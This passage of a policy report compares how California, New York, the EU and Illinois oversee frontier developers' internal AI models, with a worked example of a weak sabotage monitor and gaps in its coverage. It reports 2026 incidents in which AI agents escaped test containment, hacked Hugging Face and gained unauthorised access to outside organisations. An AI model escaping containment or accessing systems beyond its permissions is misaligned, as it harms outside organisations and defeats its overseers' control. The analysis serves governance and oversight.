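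Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the danger that an internal model will get around the company's oversight. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, noted that the bill sets no standards for these disclosures. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

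A developer must also publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. But a model legally counts as released only when outsiders can use it, so a company that keeps a model to itself doesn't have to publish a report on it.

The law's confidential filings partly fill this gap. Every three months, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells OES in writing.

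OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The state's public records law doesn't apply to the summaries or to the reports that developers must file after serious incidents. OES and the state's attorney general may pass incident reports to legislators, the governor, other agencies and the federal government, possibly with redactions, as CalMatters (2025) reported. The sharing provision doesn't mention the summaries.

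### Redactions, false statements and penalties

Under SB 53, a developer may redact the documents it must publish if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the purpose of the redaction allows, and keep the full text for five years.

The company keeps the redacted text and has no duty to send it to OES. It can redact without anyone's approval, and no outsider has to read what was removed, though METR did so for Anthropic. A company can avoid these rules, like METR's redaction tests, by writing vaguely.

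The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it should cover the confidential summaries too. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. If Anthropic had told OES in February 2026 that its biological filters covered all its contractors, the statement would have been false, but the exemption might have protected the company.

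A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to file or publish a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The embarrassment of a lawsuit probably deters developers more than the penalty does.

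### How New York's law differs

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but she objected that the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had already agreed with the legislature on changes to bring it closer to California's law. She signed the changes on 27 March 2026.

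The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's redaction rules and ban on false statements almost word for word. It also exempts the confidential filings from public records requests. The table lists the main differences.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
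| Who receives the filings | OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject |
| Schedule for summaries | Three months, or another reasonable period the developer chooses | Three months, or another reasonable period the office agrees to |
| Sharing of summaries within government | Not mentioned | At the office's discretion |
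| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes, with a published list |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |

New York's law is stricter in most of these respects. For five violations, a developer could pay up to $5 million in California and up to $13 million in New York ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other four). The New York office can also adopt rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could ask for more detail without a new law. Large developers will pay the office's running costs.

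However, the New York law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It would not cover even a company's most dangerous model if the company trained and used it entirely in California.

### One monitoring system under both laws

Suppose a large developer uses software to monitor its internal agents. The software covers 70% of agent sessions, and in a test it caught 60 of 100 simulated attempts at sabotage. On 1 May an engineer switches it off for one team, and nobody notices until 10 July.

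The company would probably mention the monitor in its published framework, because it has to explain there how it deals with models that get around oversight. But it might say only that it monitors its agents "in proportion to the risk". New York requires detail, so its office would have a better argument that this is too vague. If the company included the 70% figure and then redacted it, it would have to say something like "we removed a figure on monitoring coverage to protect our cybersecurity".

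In its confidential summary, the company might write that the risk of sabotage is low, partly because of its monitoring. Neither law requires the company to include the test result. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's guide, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, could partly fill this gap. It recommends indicators for each kind of risk, so that one report can satisfy California, New York and the European Union's code of practice, but companies are free to ignore the guide.

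| Fact about the monitor | In public | Sent to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| The company has one | Probably | Probably |
| It covers 70% of sessions | Only if the company chooses | Only if the company chooses |
| It missed 40 of 100 simulated attacks | Only if the company chooses | Only if the company chooses |
| Records of the 40 missed attacks | No | No |
| The shutdown from May to July | Probably not | Perhaps, in a later summary |

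If the company files at the end of June and September, the agency can't learn about the shutdown until 30 September, five months after it began. The faster deadlines for incidents don't apply, because an engineer switching off a monitor isn't a "critical safety incident" under either law. That term covers only death or injury caused by theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to undermine its controls.

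The shutdown could still break the law if the company had promised in its framework to monitor every team. If it had promised only "proportionate" monitoring, the attorney general would have a much harder case, which gives companies a legal reason to promise little.

A frank summary might not lead to any change either. Both laws require the agency to review developers' incident reports, but neither expressly requires it to review the summaries. Neither lets the agency order a company to improve a weak safeguard. A developer that truthfully reported that its monitor missed 40% of attacks would have met its reporting duty and could leave the monitor unchanged, unless it had committed to better performance in its framework.

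### Can the agency check what it reads?

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper conclude that both states mostly have to trust what companies tell them. The agencies receive summaries without the underlying test data, methods or logs, and neither law creates an independent way to verify the summaries. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The paper quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

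Kwon and Casper also found that important terms are undefined. Both laws require a company to explain in its framework how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines how much use is extensive, so a company could describe months of daily work as testing.

Internal models can also change a lot between summaries. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then trains further every day and connects to new tools throughout February. If the company considers each change immaterial, it doesn't have to disclose any of them, even though the model may be able to do far more by March. These changes won't appear in New York's register, which lists developers but not their internal models.

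An agency still has some ways to find problems. It can compare a summary with the company's earlier ones, its public framework and the summaries of its competitors. If one developer reports that its monitor catches 95% of simulated attacks and another drops a figure it used to include, the agency can ask why. But SB 53 doesn't oblige the company to answer OES. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before it passed. (Illinois has since made audits mandatory.)

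Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They describe the law as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own protections and disclose evidence about them, the government checks the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better laws.

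Filings are worth requiring even when the penalties are small, because a state that has read two years of summaries should at least know which questions the companies avoid. But developers with weak monitors have the most reason to describe them vaguely, so the evidence is likely to be worst in the cases that matter most.

The statute's provisions for verification are also much weaker than the phrase "trust but verify" suggests. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They think early decisions, such as how detailed the frameworks must be, will shape the system for years. One contributor to the report has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OES, which may help the agency read the filings more critically.

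### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell the state what a company left out of its summary. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or has broken SB 53.

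The protection is fairly strong for those who qualify. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors and senior officers every quarter. They don't have to share a report with a director or officer accused in it. The channel gives some employees a way to reach the board that managers can't easily block.

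But few people may qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. In the monitoring example, an engineer who maintains the monitor would probably be a covered employee, but a programmer on the team that lost its monitoring probably would not, although he might be the first to notice the loss.

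The programmer could still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. That doesn't help much if the monitor is dangerously weak but the company never promised a better one. SB 53's special protection also doesn't cover telling a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, so staff there will have to rely on other laws.

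### Disputes and enforcement

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated it when releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied this (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). That dispute concerned a public release, and outsiders would find it much harder to dispute a confidential summary because they can't read it.

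The hacking of Hugging Face in July, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, was a more serious test, and SB 53 did not cover it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the local news site Mission Local, that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the agents had apparently hurt nobody.

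The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, which did not trigger the law either.

The hack also exposed a weakness in the kind of safeguard that the confidential summaries are supposed to cover. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. OpenAI then wrote that it needed to strengthen its "monitoring during internal testing". OpenAI may have sent OES a summary that mentioned this monitoring, but the summary could hardly have described a weakness that OpenAI hadn't recognised.

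In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The request is evidence that the reporting threshold is too high, even though it is partly self-interested, since a stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then used stronger powers than OES has. He opened an investigation in September and soon served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, to learn more about the security of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). A subpoena can obtain logs and internal messages that a company would never put in a summary, but this one came only after the damage was public.

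On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products are, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta also accused OpenAI of making agents without the necessary "safeguards and monitoring" (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The suit may not test SB 53, since a state can sue over misleading statements under other laws.

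Two days later, Newsom's office announced recommendations for a stricter system in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.

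Independent verification would help most with the imagined monitor. A verifier who compared the monitor's records with a full list of agent sessions could discover the May shutdown, and a state standard could determine whether missing 40 of 100 attacks was acceptable. Wider incident reporting would help only if the new definition covered failed safeguards as well as the resulting harm.

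## The European Commission's power to inspect

The European Union goes further than California and New York. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to demand a developer's records, examine its models and appoint experts to help. A developer that refuses risks a large fine. But lawyers disagree about whether this power covers models that a company is only testing or using internally.

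### What developers report in private

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, providers have had to assess and reduce the risks from these models. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

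Most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. The code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A signatory sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a general framework for managing risk and a Model Report on each covered model. The table lists the main contents of a Model Report, as set out in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

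| Subject | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Use | How it has used the model and expects people to use it, including to develop, oversee or test other models |
| Decision to proceed | Why it considers the risk acceptable, and what would undermine that judgement |
| Tests | How it assessed the risks, and the results |
| Safeguards | Its safety and security measures, and the limitations of the safety measures |
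| Outside evaluation | Any available reports from outside evaluators, or its reasons for not using any |

The AI Office should therefore learn much more than the Californian agency does from a quarterly summary. For example, a company that knows its monitor misses many attacks would have to count that as a limitation.

The public may learn very little of this. A signatory publishes a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and only in as much detail as that requires. The summary can leave out details if publishing them would weaken the signatory's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Each company makes the first judgement about what is necessary, so two companies with similar models could publish very different amounts.

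The Model Report is also due only when a signatory places the model on the EU market, which may be long after its staff start using the model. Kwon and Casper found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the main document for purely internal systems is the general framework. A company might promise in its framework to monitor its internal agents without describing how well the monitor for a particular model works.

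A signatory must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper note that the company decides which changes are material. The duty to report serious incidents is broader because it applies throughout a model's life. The code allows five days for the first report on a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for one on serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

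### When a company needs outside evaluators

Under the code, independent external evaluators must assess a model for systemic risk, with two exceptions. A company is exempt if it has shown that the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer. It is also exempt if it can't find qualified evaluators despite reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises these rules. Evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality procedures.

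The code also gives examples of adequate access, such as letting evaluators see the model's chains of thought and internal calculations, and test the version with the fewest safety measures. Testing that version could help them compare the model with and without its safeguards, much as British and American government testers did in 2025.

A reluctant company could stretch either exception. It could call a new model "similarly safe" because the model scored the same on tests that missed the new danger, or it could start looking for evaluators too late. The second excuse is harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to use now that both have agreements with METR. The first is more worrying, because it could let a company skip outside evaluation when it has underestimated its model's danger.

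The AI Office is still working out who counts as a qualified, independent evaluator. It has held a workshop on the question and published the European Commission's report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It has also used its *Call for participants* to ask experts about embedded evaluations, in which evaluators work inside the company.

### The powers in force since August

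The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions but can use its formal powers if discussions are not enough. Under the Act, it can request information (Article 91), conduct evaluations (Article 92), request measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | It needs them to check whether the provider complies |
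| Evaluate a model | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Request measures | Ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine the provider | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

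For models on the market before August 2025, the powers start only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

In July, the European Commission set out the details of an evaluation in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for access to the computers that run it. This may include "all levels of access granted to employees", which is close to what Anthropic has voluntarily offered METR. The company must also make sure technical restrictions don't seriously hinder the evaluation.

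The Commission can make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This stops the company from using the logs to work out what the evaluators suspect, but it also makes leaks harder to trace.

When it appoints experts, the Commission must consider their links to AI companies, including contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. This could make it awkward to appoint a group like METR, which knows Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal safeguards unusually well but gained that knowledge through agreements with the companies. Such ties don't automatically rule out an expert. But if the Commission treats them very strictly, it may have to choose people who have never seen a frontier company's systems. The company can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the final decision.

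The maximum fine is large enough to matter to the biggest developers. The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million, since 3% of that is €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion.

California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company therefore takes a serious risk if it hides a safeguard's weakness when asked.

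Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the danger is urgent and there is initial evidence of a violation, the Commission can act before opening a formal case, for example by keeping a model off the market.

Market restrictions are much less useful against internal models, because a company that never sold a model has nothing to withdraw. For these models, the Commission would need its power to request specific safeguards. It can do so only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, so it has to inspect first.

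In the earlier hypothetical, a monitor missed many simulated attacks and an engineer switched it off for one team. The Commission could demand the test results, the records of the missed attacks and the monitoring logs. Evaluators with employee-level access might find the shutdown by comparing those logs with records of computing use. If the danger was serious enough, the Commission could then ask for a better monitor and fine the company for refusing. Neither American state agency can do any of this. But the Commission would first need a reason to look, which it might lack if the company had told it only that monitoring was in place.

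The AI Office also has limited staff. In June, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). They have to read Model Reports and incident reports as well as inspect companies, so the Commission will probably carry out few deep evaluations each year and rely heavily on appointed experts.

### Confidentiality and publication

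The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, and to request only data they strictly need. EU officials also have a treaty duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs. The July regulation extends these duties to appointed experts. The Commission must assess whether experts have suitable information security before appointing them, and it can dismiss those who fail to maintain it.

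A separate scientific panel advises the AI Office and can alert it to a systemic risk. Its members serve 24-month terms and sign declarations of confidentiality, according to the European Commission.

In a formal case, the Commission can make a company justify each claim that a document contains a business secret. It can also demand a redacted version with a short description of each item removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. If the two sides disagree, the Commission can decide to disclose the information, including a real business secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The company has a week to object, and at least another week must pass before disclosure.

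This is a much stronger check on redactions than California's, but it controls what the Commission may disclose and doesn't require it to publish anything. The articles on evaluations and fines also don't require it to publish what an evaluation found. The Commission could discover that a company's monitor barely worked and get the company to improve it without telling the public about either.

The regulation also lets an accused company test confidential evidence from someone else. Suppose the Commission accused a developer based on confidential security records from a company that an AI agent had hacked. A few outside lawyers and technical experts working for the developer could normally read the full records, perhaps only at the Commission's premises. They couldn't share what they read with the developer, whose staff would see a redacted version. The developer could then challenge the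 evidence without learning how the hacked company protects its systems.

### The summer incidents and the Commission's inquiries

Two incidents gave the Commission a reason to use these powers almost as soon as it had them. One was the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI disclosed in July. In the other, one of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In both cases containment failed during the company's own tests, so the failures involved internal safeguards that customers never see.

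OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The hack fell below California's reporting threshold. The European rules gave the authorities an earlier formal role, although OpenAI had already told the public about the hack.

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers on security, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, didn't name the companies. On 9 October she told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether the models ran in environments they couldn't break out of, external evaluation, and how the companies monitored the use of their models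 (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The panel met that day to discuss models escaping control.

The Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which drew on a Euronews report. A tester relying on voluntary cooperation would have had to accept those documents or try to persuade the companies to provide more, whereas the Commission could set a deadline and threaten a fine. It hasn't published the replies, so outsiders can't judge whether it got better answers.

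Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal case against either company.

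Opening a case would mainly start the procedure that can lead to a fine, since the Commission can already request information and evaluate models. It would not mean that the Commission had found a violation. If the relevant conduct ended in July 2026, the Commission would initially have until July 2031 to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, normally up to a total of ten years.

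OpenAI might still argue that the Commission can't punish it for the Hugging Face hack, because its agents carried it out before 2 August, when the power to fine took effect. The Commission could answer that the underlying duties had applied since August 2025. Its case would be stronger if it found that weak containment had continued after 2 August.

### Does the Act cover internal projects?

Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules are perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Several lawyers doubt this, for two reasons.

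The Act's research exemption covers "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. On a plain reading, this includes a company's tests of an unreleased model, even if a test goes badly wrong. The exemption doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase means tests that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation, so an agent's accidental escape doesn't clearly qualify.

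A second, narrower exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper don't think it excludes much internal use. A model that writes a company's everyday software, for instance, has a commercial purpose as well.

The other reason for doubt is that the duties for general-purpose models depend on someone placing the model on the EU market, as the scope provisions in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) show. A company that keeps a model to itself may never do so. For AI systems, which are finished applications built on models, the Act also covers "putting into service", which includes a company's own use within the EU. Kwon and Casper therefore see several ways the Act could cover internal use, including when a company builds a model into such a system, but courts haven't ruled on the limits.

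The Act's introductory notes, which guide interpretation but aren't binding, support both sides. They exclude a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same notes, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The table applies these provisions to four situations. The answers are rough, since no court has ruled on any of them.

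| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company runs new tests on a model it already sells in the EU | Probably | The testing exemption covers only the period before release |
| A model escapes during a test, and the company releases it later | Disputed | The test came before release, but providers must also assess risks from development |
| An unreleased model does essential work for a product sold in the EU | Possibly | The use may not count as purely internal |
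| A company in California uses a model only for its own research and never sells it | Probably not | Nobody places the model on the EU market or uses it in the EU |

The Commission's best argument is that the Act requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Providers also have to notify the Commission while they are still developing a model, which would make little sense if the law did not apply before release. The sources in Bloomberg's report similarly argued that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

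The companies can reply that a duty to assess risks from development applies only to models within the scope of the Act, and that the Commission can't use it to cancel an express exemption. Broad exemptions also protect useful testing. Developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and a company that feared a fine after every failed test might run fewer or easier tests, which would be bad for safety. But that is a stronger argument for protecting careful testing than for excusing weak containment, especially when outsiders are harmed.

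The Commission therefore has a stronger case if it asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic properly assessed and protected the models they sell in Europe, using the incidents as evidence. It would have a much weaker case over a model that its developer has no plan to release, like Anthropic's Model 2. If the courts accept the narrow reading, a developer could avoid a Model Report and the Commission's inspectors by keeping its most capable model internal, even if its staff used the model every day.

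The first cases may not settle whether the Act covers internal tests. If a company offers to strengthen its safeguards, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and declare that no further action is necessary. OpenAI or Anthropic could agree to better containment without admitting that the Act applies, and the Commission might accept to get the improvement sooner. That would probably make the tests safer, but the next developer could still argue that its internal models are exempt.

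## Mandatory audits in Illinois and the licensing of auditors

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The audits will give the state more information than the companies' own accounts, though it won't inspect the companies itself, as the European Commission can. The requirement is part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the first US state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

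The act takes much from California's SB 53, including the confidential summaries about internal models, the redaction rules and the ban on misleading statements, and its main addition is the audit.

### What the act requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of the same companies that California's strictest rules cover, those that reach both 10²⁶ calculations in training and $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with a very capable model but little revenue therefore wouldn't need an audit.

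The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

| Question | What the act says |
|---|---|
| What can the auditor see? | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full text of documents the company published with redactions |
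| How can the company protect secrets? | It can restrict notes and copies, make the auditor read on its premises and require confidentiality |
| Who is independent? | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result |
| Who is competent? | An auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety |
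| What must the company keep? | The unredacted audit report, for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years |
| What must it publish? | A high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report, within 30 days of receiving it |
| What may it redact? | The same kinds of information as under SB 53, such as trade secrets |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

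In Illinois, the auditor will read what a company removes from its public documents, which California's SB 53 doesn't require any outsider to do. The auditor also checks compliance with the section of the Illinois act that contains the redaction rules, so it can presumably say whether each redaction was necessary, as METR did under an agreement with Anthropic.

The act gives auditors a right to "materials" but doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the models. An auditor could argue that both are reasonably necessary, and a reluctant company could reply that it has handed over every document the law requires.

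The published report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, and disclose any conflicts of interest, none of which the White House accord requires. A reader should therefore be able to tell a review of policies from an investigation that included logs, unless the company redacts those details.

The company makes its redactions after the auditor has finished, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive only the redacted version. The attorney general could probably obtain the rest in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue. The next year's auditor could object to an unjustified redaction, though by then the information might be a year old.

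### Compliance and effectiveness

The audit tests whether a company complies with the act, not whether its safeguards work. FMG Law's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes it as a check on compliance with the company's own safety framework. Under the statute, the auditor also checks the company's transparency reports, confidential summaries and public statements about risk, but not its compliance with the duty to report serious incidents, which is in a different section. The company still writes the framework, and the act sets no minimum level of protection.

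Suppose two companies monitor their internal agents for sabotage, and attacks are equally likely in any session.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in its framework | To monitor every session | To monitor "in proportion to the risk" |
| Sessions it monitors | 95% | 20% |
| Attacks its monitor catches in those sessions | 90% | 60% |
| Share of all attacks caught | 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 86% | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% |
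| Likely result of a compliance audit | It broke its promise | It complied |

Company A's monitoring is about seven times as effective, but only Company A risks a penalty. Someone comparing the two audit reports might trust the wrong company.

Some parts of the act bring the audit closer to a test of effectiveness. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out. If Company B had told the public that its monitoring was excellent, the auditor would need to know how many attacks the monitoring missed to judge whether that statement was misleading.

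Auditors also have to decide which failures matter. They must report whether the company "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, but the act defines neither term. In the earlier example, an engineer switched off one team's monitor for ten weeks, from May to July. Even if the company had promised to monitor every team, an auditor might call that gap immaterial and leave it out of the report.

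### Who may call themselves an auditor

California and Virginia have begun by regulating auditors rather than requiring audits. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires AI developers to hire an auditor.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider applicants' technical staff, independence and methods. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

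ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* says the bill aims to create an independent way to judge whether safeguards "perform as intended". That is closer to a test of effectiveness than the Illinois audit is. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have gone further by creating both minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety. The final law does not have these two sets of standards, and applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods.

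Developers also lost an incentive to use these organisations. An early version of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. This is probably better for people harmed by AI, since a lenient certificate doesn't give a developer that presumption, but fewer developers may volunteer for audits.

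The other Californian law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls an AI system must have to comply with state law, so the register will include auditors of ordinary business software as well as of frontier models.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets detailed rules for auditors, who can't assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They must list anything within the agreed scope that they didn't assess, and any important gaps in their access. This would help expose an audit that stopped at written policies, but the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone but the company. Illinois requires publication but doesn't expressly require a list of gaps, so the two laws would work better together.

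California requires auditors to keep the evidence behind their conclusions for ten years, but Illinois lets a company forbid auditors to copy or keep its documents. A firm that wanted to use one audit for both states would have to negotiate a way to preserve the evidence, perhaps on the company's own premises.

Auditors register by submitting their qualifications, methods and contact details. They don't have to pass an exam, so registration isn't a licence in the usual sense, and the state must say on its website that it is not an endorsement. The state can remove auditors that break the rules, so the register may be more useful for punishing violations than for identifying good auditors.

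The original version of Virginia's HB 797, summarised in VPAP's *HB797* (2026), would have had a state technology agency license verification organisations. Legislators reduced the bill to a study. The enacted text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires a joint commission to examine whether a framework for such organisations is feasible. The commission has to consider licensing only if it recommends one.

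| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | 9 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 8 April 2026 |
| Result | Criteria for designating auditors | A compulsory register | A study |
| Deadline | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 November 2026 |
| Dropped from earlier versions | Separate compliance and safety standards | A ban on joining an audited company for 12 months after the audit | State licences |

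Virginia budgeted $25,000 for the study. The commission had apparently not published its report by early December, a month after the deadline. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* suggests that legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027, but HB 797 does not require them to.

### The supporters' case

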